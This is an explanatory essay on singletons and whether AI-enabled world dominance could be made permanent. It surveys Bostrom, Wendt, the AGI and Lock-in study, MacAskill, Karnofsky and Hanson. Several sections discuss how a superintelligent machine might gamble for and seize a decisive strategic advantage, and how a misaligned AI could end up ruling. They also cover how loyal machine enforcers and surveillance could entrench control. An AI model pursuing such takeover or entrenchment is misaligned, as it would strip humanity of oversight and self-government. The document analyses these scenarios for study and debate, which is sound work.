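# Singletons and the stability of AI dominance: whether a lead in power can be made to last

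## What a singleton is and how holding power differs from gaining it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its political sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Arguably, no authority has ever governed all of humankind (*World Government*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so the idea describes a possible future. Much of the interest in it comes from artificial intelligence. Whoever first builds machines that outdo people at research, planning and war might pull far ahead, and so might the machines themselves. The question is then whether anyone could make such a lead last.

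To rule the world permanently, someone would have to gain a lead, turn it into control over everyone else, and then keep that control. History gives little reason to assume that a lead will result in lasting rule. The Qin dynasty, for example, conquered the last of its rival Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC and fell about fifteen years later.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Being able to destroy the world is also not enough to rule it, because a ruler may need to be safe from every attack that others can mount, now or later.

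An actor can have such a lead without using it to take control. For four years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not come to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the American postwar plan for atomic energy collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could easily outvote his own on the Security Council and so secure US dominance for a generation. The article also reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back at such a moment would not hold back an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

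*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state might use superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to turn its lead into lasting power. The state would forcibly stop every other AI programme and, in exchange, promise other states non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. States that expect this treatment have good reason to act beforehand. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists three barriers to victory for a state racing for superintelligence: war with other great powers, loss of control over the system, and the concentration of power.

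Keeping control is a separate problem from gaining it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into "a durable advantage", perhaps even an "eternal 1991". The West did have a lead in 1991, but that does not show that such a lead can last forever.

### Bostrom's definition

In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect each other.

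Very different regimes pass this test. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. His oddest examples have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who hold them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also be a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another, and they can check who complies. Once enough people have adopted it, the holdouts do better by joining. The code spreads to everyone, and if it prescribes enough, the whole world pursues its goals in a coordinated way.

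A singleton may contain many kinds of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may choose its goals by vote. A machine singleton could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while staying almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, though some would. This warning matters when judging whether a singleton would decay, because the available examples of decay come from human organisations.

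Because the definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent *any* threat to its supremacy, a regime that fell to a rival would turn out never to have been one. Read this way, the claim that singletons last is close to true by definition, and it doesn't help us decide whether a particular government or AI is a singleton. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a long study of how stable a society could become with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It starts from a "dominant institution", which is easier to recognise. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic superiority, at least for the time being, and aims to keep it. This definition leaves open whether the institution will succeed.

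Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he bases his case for wanting one on this ability. A singleton could end arms races and prevent a scramble for space that wastes resources everyone might have shared. If people set it up early enough, it could stop a single state or clique from using a technological lead to take nearly everything. It could also redirect evolutionary pressures that would otherwise push the population toward a terrible outcome.

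Bostrom also sees dangers in a singleton. If it goes bad, it takes a whole civilisation with it. Extra layers of bureaucracy may use more resources than coordination saves, and trying to impose a singleton by force on powerful opponents carries its own risks. Today a badly run state may lose ground to competitors or be invaded. Its people can leave, foreign inventions reach it, and the example of happier countries encourages reformers and revolutionaries. A bad singleton would face none of this. Such pressures from abroad have helped to end many regimes, which implies, though Bostrom doesn't say so outright, that the absence of outsiders creates both a singleton's worst danger and its best prospect of lasting.

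### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He argues that history shows a long trend toward higher levels of organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational bodies and regional alliances, and that this trend points toward a single unit. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI might make central control easier, though he grants that cryptography makes it harder. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could use it to stop others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton, especially after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew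 out of world wars.

These reasons are about whether a singleton will form. A trend in the size of political units is poor evidence about how long the final one will survive. The note has two sentences on lifespan. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. He gives no probability that future technology will make this possible. The full case for permanence, in which AI replaces the officials and soldiers on whom rulers now depend, came later.

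### Wendt's world state

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, reached a similar conclusion by an argument that does not involve AI. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and argues that two forces push toward it. First, states with no common government arm against each other and copy each other's advances, which makes war ever more destructive. Second, individuals and groups struggle for recognition until others treat them as full subjects with rights.

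Wendt concedes that costlier war would not be enough by itself to produce a world state, because nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. In his account, the demand for recognition also moves the world through five stages, from a war of all against all to states that respect each other's sovereignty, then to a society that renounces war, then to collective security, in which states defend one another, and finally to a world state. Every earlier stage leaves somebody exposed to violence without redress, so the struggle resumes. He guessed that the process would take another 100 to 200 years. As evidence, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) stood by the conclusion and called a world state the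 only stable equilibrium in global politics.

Few theorists have followed Wendt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as something of an outlier and contrasts him with realists, who think states will keep guarding their sovereignty. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little besides death is beyond human choice. Immanuel Kant had earlier worried that political unification would not last, because laws lose their force as a government widens its range, and a universal despotism would eventually lapse into anarchy.

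Wendt's world state meets only part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it would control organised violence but could leave taxation, schooling and culture to today's countries. The more important difference is how each would hold together. Wendt believes that a world empire won by conquest would be unstable in the long run, because subjects whom the conqueror does not recognise will try to break away. If the conqueror did recognise them, the empire could settle into a stable world state, though outside shocks could still break it up. Bostrom's singleton could make itself permanent through surveillance and mind control, without anyone's consent. Wendt's objection therefore holds unless a ruler can easily watch every subject and stop every revolt, in which case unrecognised subjects may keep trying to break away without success.

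### How long counts as lasting

Lock-in is an event after which some important, previously open feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. A singleton might lock in its own rule, but lock-in does not require a ruler. Human extinction is one example, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives another, in which independent groups leave for space in so many directions that nobody could ever coordinate them again. Lock-in can also be partial. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century.

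Writers use "lock-in" for stability over very different lengths of time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, applies the term to anything that stays stable for centuries or longer. *AGI and Lock-in* sets the threshold for a civilisation's values at millions of years.

A simple calculation shows how far apart these standards are. The hazard rate is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next unit of time, here a year. A regime with a constant hazard rate *h* survives one year with probability 1 − *h* and *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*, which is very nearly exp(−*ht*) when *h* is small.

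| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | effectively none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | effectively none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.7 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, a ruler must keep the annual risk of losing power below about 0.7 in a million. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.1% gives the ruler a good chance of lasting a century, but no realistic chance of lasting a million years.

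The hazard may fall over time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant actor could first secure a few decades of stability, then use them to secure a few centuries. In that case, the sum of the hazards over all the years replaces *ht* in the formula. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the sums for successive centuries are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. These never add up to more than 2, so the chance of lasting for ever is exp(−2), or about 14%. But if the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to the regime's age, from 1% at age 100 to 0.5% at age 200 and 0.1% at age 1,000, the sum grows without limit. A regime that has reached its hundredth year then has one chance in 10,000 of reaching its millionth. To have any chance of lasting for ever, a regime needs a hazard that falls quickly and approaches zero. Even a constant yearly chance of one in 100,000 that something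 unforeseen goes wrong would rule out permanence.

The same compounding can work in favour of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. That is right, but its importance depends on how stable the state is. If a singleton has a chance *p* of forming in each year without one, and a chance *h* of collapsing in each year it exists, the world spends a share *p*/(*p* + *h*) of the long run under a singleton. With *p* at 0.1% and *h* at 1%, the share is about 9%. With *h* at one in a million, it is 99.9%. Bostrom's hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form could therefore be true even if the world spends most of the future without one.

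An argument that power will last may be sound for one length of time and fail for another. Loyal security forces might keep a ruler in power for several decades, but over centuries a human ruler also needs successors. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and fell to foreign armies, which a ruler of the whole world would not face. The economist Robin Hanson remarks in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

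There are three views on whether dominance would last. The first is that AI would let a dominant institution make its rule permanent. The second, which Hanson defends, is that unrivalled rule decays from within, through what he calls rot. The third is that rivals catch up with a leader or combine against it, perhaps through the preventive action that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) anticipates when one state nears a "strategic monopoly" on power. Their proponents disagree about whether leads in AI widen or close, how hard it is to police everyone else, and whether a ruler's agents stay loyal.

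## The view that a dominant AI could rule indefinitely

### Why a machine might use a lead that a state would not

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a human organisation to use it to form a singleton. KatjaGrace (2014) lists this among the main claims of the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide for an online reading group. Bostrom considers whether each of the things that hold people back from using such an advantage would also restrain a machine.

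An AI might gamble for power where a state would not. A state will not normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, because each further gain matters less to it than the last. A machine that valued every unit of territory equally would take the bet if the odds were slightly better. People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, or they settle for an outcome that is good enough. And they don't know what will happen after they take power. Revolutions that succeed often fail to produce what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might foresee the results better and so be more willing to take an irreversible step.

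Human conspirators have a further reason to hesitate, which is that their allies may later turn on them. Suppose 100 people are in a position to seize power, and 60 of them could shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone who sees this coming has good reason to defend the existing rules. A single machine with one set of goals does not have this problem, because its parts have no private ambitions and rivals cannot poach or bribe them. This unity would also help it keep secrets and pursue long-term plans.

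Finally, a large enough lead could let a country take power with little destruction. While the United States had its nuclear monopoly, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but a war of conquest would have been almost unthinkably destructive. Bostrom imagines a lead so large that one country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, or could persuade their populations to disarm willingly.

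For these reasons a machine might lack human restraint, but it wouldn't have to, since its builders could give it limited goals or firm prohibitions. The point about conspirators also assumes that the machine is one agent. As KatjaGrace notes, copies of an AI program could together outdo the rest of humanity while working for many different owners, and then nobody would have a decisive advantage. Even a machine willing to take power might not be able to hold it for a million years, so that claim needs a separate argument.

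### Preserving a goal and finding agents to pursue it

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made that argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assert three things, all on the condition that AGI exists:

- People could preserve detailed specifications of their values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build institutions that competently pursue those values until something external stops them, or until the values themselves require them to stop.
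- If those who hold the great bulk of economic and military power jointly created one and equipped it to defend itself, it could carry on for millions of years at least, and perhaps for trillions.

The argument assumes only AI at roughly the human level, not superintelligence. The third assertion begins with an agreement, so the argument doesn't require a conqueror either. Its proponents acknowledge that the necessary methods might take some time to develop after AGI arrives.

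The argument that AGI could preserve values starts from the limits of writing. The Bible has influenced people for many centuries, but nobody can ask its writers about dilemmas that later technology created. With AGI, an institution's founders could leave behind a mind, either an emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. The institution could start the stored mind afresh for each unclear case and ask for a judgment. Error-correcting storage, with copies in many places, would protect the mind against everything except a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

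An institution also needs agents who will carry out the judgment. Today it has to employ humans, who want survival, status and sex as well as whatever their employer wants. Engineers might design AI systems with fewer competing desires, test them in many simulated crises and perhaps read their thoughts. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that humanity knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. But they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than researchers usually discuss. Human-level systems would be enough for it. Having banned rival AI, it could take its time and spend heavily on checking its own. It could also accept an imperfect match with its founders' values. For example, an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction need not decide every borderline case as the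 founders would, as long as it stops flagrant violations.

AI systems that are loyal at first might not stay loyal, because an AI that acts in the world must keep learning, and its goals may not be separable from its other knowledge. The institution could reset its systems often, have them supervise one another and put hard questions to a vote among copies. If that were not enough, it could stop them from considering whatever arguments unsettled them. It could even halt philosophy altogether, and then technological progress, to prevent situations the founders had not foreseen.

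An important exception arises if careful reasoning leads every thinker to similar moral conclusions, whatever they believed at the start. An institution that allowed free inquiry could not then keep arbitrary founding values, and rulers could make such values permanent only by suppressing some philosophy.

### The four causes of past instability

Many rulers have wanted their rule to last, but it did not. *AGI and Lock-in* attributes their failures to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion, and argues that each of these causes might disappear.

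A government of the whole world would have no foreigners to conquer it or unsettle it by example. The Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Isolated Japan almost completely suppressed firearms, but it took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this proves little, because one has been technologically feasible for only a short time.

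Ageing forces every human ruler to hand over power eventually, and a successor may have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might one day abolish ageing, and an AI would not age at all. But the same study cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This implies that most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age.

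New technology changes which values succeed. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. These shifts would end at technological maturity, when no major inventions are left to make. They could end sooner under a dominant institution, because new values usually displace old ones when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it implausible that one invention would help a weak faction enough to overthrow a ruler with an overwhelming lead and any number of loyal machines.

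Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which loyal machines would not do. Others defeat forces that stay loyal, but this becomes impossible once the ruler is strong enough. Since machines would also run the power stations and factories, a general strike would not hurt the regime. Its opponents would have to attack it, so it would need to watch mainly for people building weapons of mass destruction or a rival organisation, or trying to leave for space. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that even constant surveillance of every individual would take only a small fraction of what such an economy could produce. The regime would need censorship much less than human autocrats do, because the opinions of unarmed subjects would not threaten it. It might even let them change its policies by voting.

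Removing only some of these causes would do little to make a regime last indefinitely. Suppose each of the four ends 1% of regimes a year. Together they end about 4%, so the average regime lasts about 25 years. Without one cause, the average rises to about 33 years, and without three it rises to 100. To last a million years, a regime must almost completely eliminate all four. Sandberg's result about dictators fits this pattern.

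### Disasters, aliens and hackers

An institution that keeps copies of its software, and the resources to rebuild, all over the world could survive any local disaster, and global disasters are rare. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. If that risk, roughly one in a million a year, stayed constant and nothing else went wrong, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

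The argument therefore depends on AI being hardier than people, and there are good reasons to expect this. Biological diseases would not infect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sunlight crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared. The brightening Sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, so any institution would have to leave Earth to last longer than that.

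Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit several limits. An alien civilisation might be stronger than the institution when the two first meet, though the models they cite suggest that this is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out. In judging how much control a ruler would need, they are most unsure about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage under a centralised regime that it could not do in a world with many separate powers.

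The danger from hackers deserves more weight than it gets, because it weakens the argument from redundancy. Storing a thousand copies in a thousand places helps when failures are independent, as with earthquakes. If every copy has the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can exploit it in all of them at once. The institution could run several different designs, but it would then have to ensure that all of them stayed loyal.

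### Feasible, but how likely?

*AGI and Lock-in* is about whether a permanent institution would be feasible, not whether anyone will build one. It treats the arguments about preserving values and resisting disruption as solid, but expresses less confidence that AI agents could remain faithful. It finds no credible objection to total stability, though it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. It still considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

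They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long while completely stagnant. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and would leave more time for aliens or unknown physical events to interfere. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is probably possible, and say their arguments fairly robustly support assigning this a probability of at least 20%.

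Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several motives for wanting such lasting stability, though perhaps almost no one would build an institution that they themselves could not later change. Many groups might agree that some catastrophes must never happen even once. If fast-thinking machines packed generations of political upheaval into a few years, leaders might need much more stability just to live out their natural lives. A very rich society could also buy stability without giving up much else. In Bostrom's account, human leaders are reluctant to gamble for the whole world because each further gain matters less to them. Once a leader has the world, the same diminishing value makes it attractive to spend part of a vast income on keeping it.

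### MacAskill's case that it could happen soon

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill moves from what is feasible to what is likely. He answers the objection that, extinction aside, nothing we do now will have effects that last into the very long run.

He describes how a world power could enforce a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then put the AGI in charge of the country or make every military and police machine obey the constitution. The world power would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not strayed, as if the US Supreme Court could still consult Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

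MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler might also design the rest of the population to approve of him, so that he would not need to watch them. Most future beings will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences.

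Wendt objects that a world empire is unstable because unrecognised subjects try to break away. A ruler could get around this by designing subjects who might never want to break away. But it would have to get the preferences of an entire population right, and people who were already alive would keep their old ones unless they chose or were forced to change them.

Lasting power might not require a singleton. Scholars of international relations use the term "defence-dominance" for conditions in which territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found new weapons. MacAskill argues that if defenders still had the advantage when technology reached maturity, a balance of power could last indefinitely, with several regimes each ruling their own part of the world or of space.

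A leader would not need all these technologies at the beginning. Suppose that the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. They could use those years to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach. He suggests that the American founders might have done so, because if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on the liberal values in its constitution, those values could persist for an extremely long time.

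The idea depends on what "very probably" means. Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to about 1.3 million years. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, they have a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. At 95% the chance is 42%, and at 99% it is 84%. Escape velocity can therefore make very long rule plausible without perfect security at any stage, but rule can be permanent only if the risk in each period also shrinks fast enough.

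MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a large fall would mean that events had settled much of what is now open. The estimate could mean either a one-third chance that this century settles everything or certainty that it settles a third of the total, so it is not equivalent to a one-in-three chance of a singleton. Constitutions, treaties and the division of space could all contribute without a single ruler. MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and does not derive it from a model.

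He gives several reasons for expecting such events soon. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He expects rapid progress in AI to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. He also thinks that people who gain power will usually try to keep it, and he cites religious and political purges as evidence. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

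Another of MacAskill's examples is less helpful to his case. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. These purges are good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their values, but Mary's religious settlement did not survive her, so MacAskill has to rely on the technology to show that rulers would now succeed.

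### Karnofsky's doubts about his own argument

Holden Karnofsky had already used lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of the series and called his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Two years later Riedel published the fuller argument with Finnveden and Shulman.

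Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing. He lists ageing, natural disasters, the turnover of generations, the inability of governments to monitor everything, and the wish of elected leaders to keep improving people's lives, which may fade when little is left to improve. But he sees no particular reason for technology to end competition between societies, so a government in complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

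Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition might still end. The first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of centuries of progress within a few months. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might prove easy to defend. If none of this happens, he expects one of two other futures. In one, competition fills the galaxy with ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, an outcome that is predictable although no one chose it. In the other, the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect its diversity.

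Even if nothing were locked in permanently, a weaker form of his larger argument would hold, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

### What happens if a premise fails

The argument for indefinite rule depends mainly on the premise of uncontested dominance, which removes foreign enemies, makes rebellion hopeless and allows the ruler to ban better AI. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that an institution already has such dominance and examines whether the institution could keep it. Without that assumption, much depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Several AI-run states might each last a very long time if defence is easier, but if attack is easier, even a perfectly loyal army of machines may lose to a larger one.

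The argument also needs alignment to succeed both before and after a ruler becomes dominant. After the ruler has banned its rivals, it can use slow and costly methods to make its AI safe. But while it is still competing, its AI has to keep up with everyone else's, and there is less time for checking. A flaw missed during the race might be present in the systems that later do the inspecting.

A permanent regime might still be possible if alignment failed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the likely result would be a world ruled by misaligned AI, but they do not discuss whether institutions in such a world could be stable. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a machine to seize control would still apply. However, a machine ruler that relied on copies and successors would need them to share its goals, so it would face a version of the alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve.

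If alignment holds at first but doesn't last, a ruler can still fall back on stagnation, but it would have to stop progress everywhere, among its subjects as well as its own machines. If it stops progress too early, it may never develop the means to leave Earth.

Another weakness in the case for millions of years is that it relies on elimination. Its proponents list the things that have ended regimes and explain how each might disappear, but they acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive. An overlooked danger that is too rare to matter over 1,000 years could still be almost certain to end a regime within a million. The best reply in *AGI and Lock-in* is that the institution would learn from each mistake it noticed, so its risks would fall over time. This would require a ruler without competitors to keep noticing and correcting its mistakes even though nobody could punish it for failing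 to.

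## The view that unrivalled rule decays from within

Robin Hanson doubts that a ruler without competitors would keep correcting its mistakes. He argues that large systems rot, becoming less flexible and less effective as they age, and that competition replaces those that have declined. If he is right, a world government or a dominant AI that removed its rivals would also remove the competition that keeps institutions working.

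### Why immortality is not enough

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* makes an earlier version of his case that immortal AGI could keep a ruler's values in force indefinitely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published the same year, Hanson replies that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. He argues that many immortals could compete with one another, and notes that bacteria compete although people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

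Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change greatly. People's values also change within a single lifetime. Software can last forever, but it too changes and degrades. Some people expect AGI to keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot disturb, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* responds to the point about people. MacAskill expects people to become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a religious zealot could choose to be certain for ever. Fixing values in this way would prevent value drift, but the zealots could still run a government that works a little worse every year.

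Hanson concludes that MacAskill's story needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and also imposes them everywhere. The only scenario he finds even remotely adequate is a sudden leap ("foom") in which one AI quickly outgrows the abilities of all humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of such leaps. *AGI and Lock-in* has since described a route without one, in which the major powers agree to create the dominant institution. MacAskill now thinks there is an over one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress as AI improves AI, will start within ten years. But even that would not give one AI control of the world if several developers sped up together.

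Hanson thinks lock-in is possible. MacAskill wants institutions that can limit competition between cultures while humanity reflects on its values, but Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to do this could itself lock in values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

### What renews and what rots

*Will World Government Rot?*, where Hanson makes his main case, begins with biology. Individual organisms grow, decline and die, and most species may slowly rot as they adapt to one stable environment. Yet life as a whole has kept accumulating innovations and spreading into new places, because newer organisms and species replace those that fail. An industry with many firms renews itself in a similar way. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so if it decayed, the whole system would decay with it.

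Hanson spent nine years as a software engineer and thinks software shows the mechanism best. He explains it in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Engineers divide a large program into modules so that they can change one without touching the rest. Then new hardware arrives, or customers want a new feature, and the engineers have to make matching changes in several modules at once. Those modules now depend on each other, so a later change to one forces changes to the others. Each change takes more work than the last. Engineers can "refactor" the program, or tidy its overall structure, but this works less well each time, and eventually they throw the program away and write a new one. Hanson calls this growing difficulty of making useful changes "rot", and it can happen even to a file whose bits have all stayed the same.

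The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. He says that years of updates have made programs such as Linux and the web server Apache more flexible. Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer and now runs much of the internet, and Apache's name is a pun on "a patched server". In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson replies that these programs have lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and nobody needed to change it. When a new problem calls for a different architecture, people usually start again. Hanson's reply is plausible, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because he can say that any program that lasts must have had a stable problem.

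His other evidence varies in strength:

- **Law.** Legal systems also grow more complex and harder to change. Hanson says that 150 years ago most people could argue their own case in court, whereas now they need a lawyer. The emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law was a kind of refactoring, and Napoleon later adapted the result.
- **Firms.** Kaoru Hosono and colleagues (2020) are his source for the claim that older firms grow more slowly. But he also cites Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) for the finding that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age.
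- **Industries.** Innovation falls when a few firms dominate. Both papers that Hanson cites for this concern an "inverted U", in which innovation is greatest at a middling level of competition. That fits his fear of a single ruler, but it doesn't imply that more competition is always better. He also blames strict regulation for the rising cost of nuclear power, which is evidence about heavy rules and not about age.
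- **Empires.** Hanson cites Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* (2009) for the claim that empires consistently rise and then fall, and he later added a statistical study of how premodern states age. These empires had outsiders to contend with, so their falls don't tell us how long one without any would last.

Hanson leaves the question open. He asks which features of a system determine whether it renews itself or decays, and whether keeping global institutions very simple, with few parts that depend on each other, would be enough to prevent decay.

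Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, uses Hanson's argument to object to the idea that future groups will be "immortal", never changing, dying or rotting, and holding the same power for a very long time. He accepts that AGI could make some kinds of lock-in more likely, but he finds the strong version plausible but unlikely. He also opposes delaying AI by a century to make lock-in more achievable, because a world that restricted innovation for so long might rot on a large scale and have a much bleaker future. Barnett offers these as quick and loose answers. His last point treats rot as something people would have to live with under lock-in, rather than something that would promptly end it.

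### Losing performance without losing power

Decay would make a ruler perform worse, but it might not remove the ruler from power. The evidence about firms points this way. If old firms grow more slowly than young ones but die no more often, they have decayed without becoming more likely to fail.

Callard suggests on the podcast that government agencies are immune to rot, since they hardly ever close. Hanson answers that an agency might be "slowly decaying in performance but still retained", because it faces little competition and nobody can easily prove that it is doing a bad job. Armies can decay unnoticed during a long peace, until the next war shows how bad they have become.

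Hanson has himself argued that a world government, even a harmful one, could more easily preserve itself because it would face no outside threats. *Will World Government Rot?* lists an entrenched totalitarian regime among the dangers of global governance. Bostrom also observed that a bad singleton would have no rival to overtake it. A world government could therefore rot and still be secure.

Hanson has predicted that the first world government would promise more than it could deliver and leave many people vowing never to try again. A foreign threat often unites a nation, but a world government could not rely on one to keep people loyal. This is a good reason to expect a human world government to fail, but it matters much less for a ruler whose police and soldiers are machines, if the machines stay loyal.

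How long a decaying ruler stays in power depends on how fast it weakens relative to its subjects. Suppose a ruler starts out 1,000 times as strong as any group of its subjects, and its strength relative to theirs falls by 1% a year. The two sides will be equal after about 690 years, or about 6,900 years if the yearly loss is 0.1%. But if the subjects decay as fast as the ruler, the ratio never changes and the ruler stays in power while everyone gets weaker. This could easily happen under a government that stifles innovation everywhere.

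The same calculation gives less support to the idea that rule could last a million years. To stay ahead for that long, the ruler could lose no more than about 0.0007% of its relative strength a year. Nobody would notice such a small decline, so the ruler would need some way of renewing itself even when it had no visible problem. It would also have to survive every emergency, such as a new disease, that required abilities it had allowed to weaken.

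### Restoring old versions or standing still

People who think such rule could last indefinitely can reply that an AI institution would not have to age, because it could restore its systems to earlier versions or stop changing. Hanson accepts part of this. He has guessed that human minds copied into computers would become fragile after a few centuries of subjective time, and that fresh copies of young people would then have to replace them.

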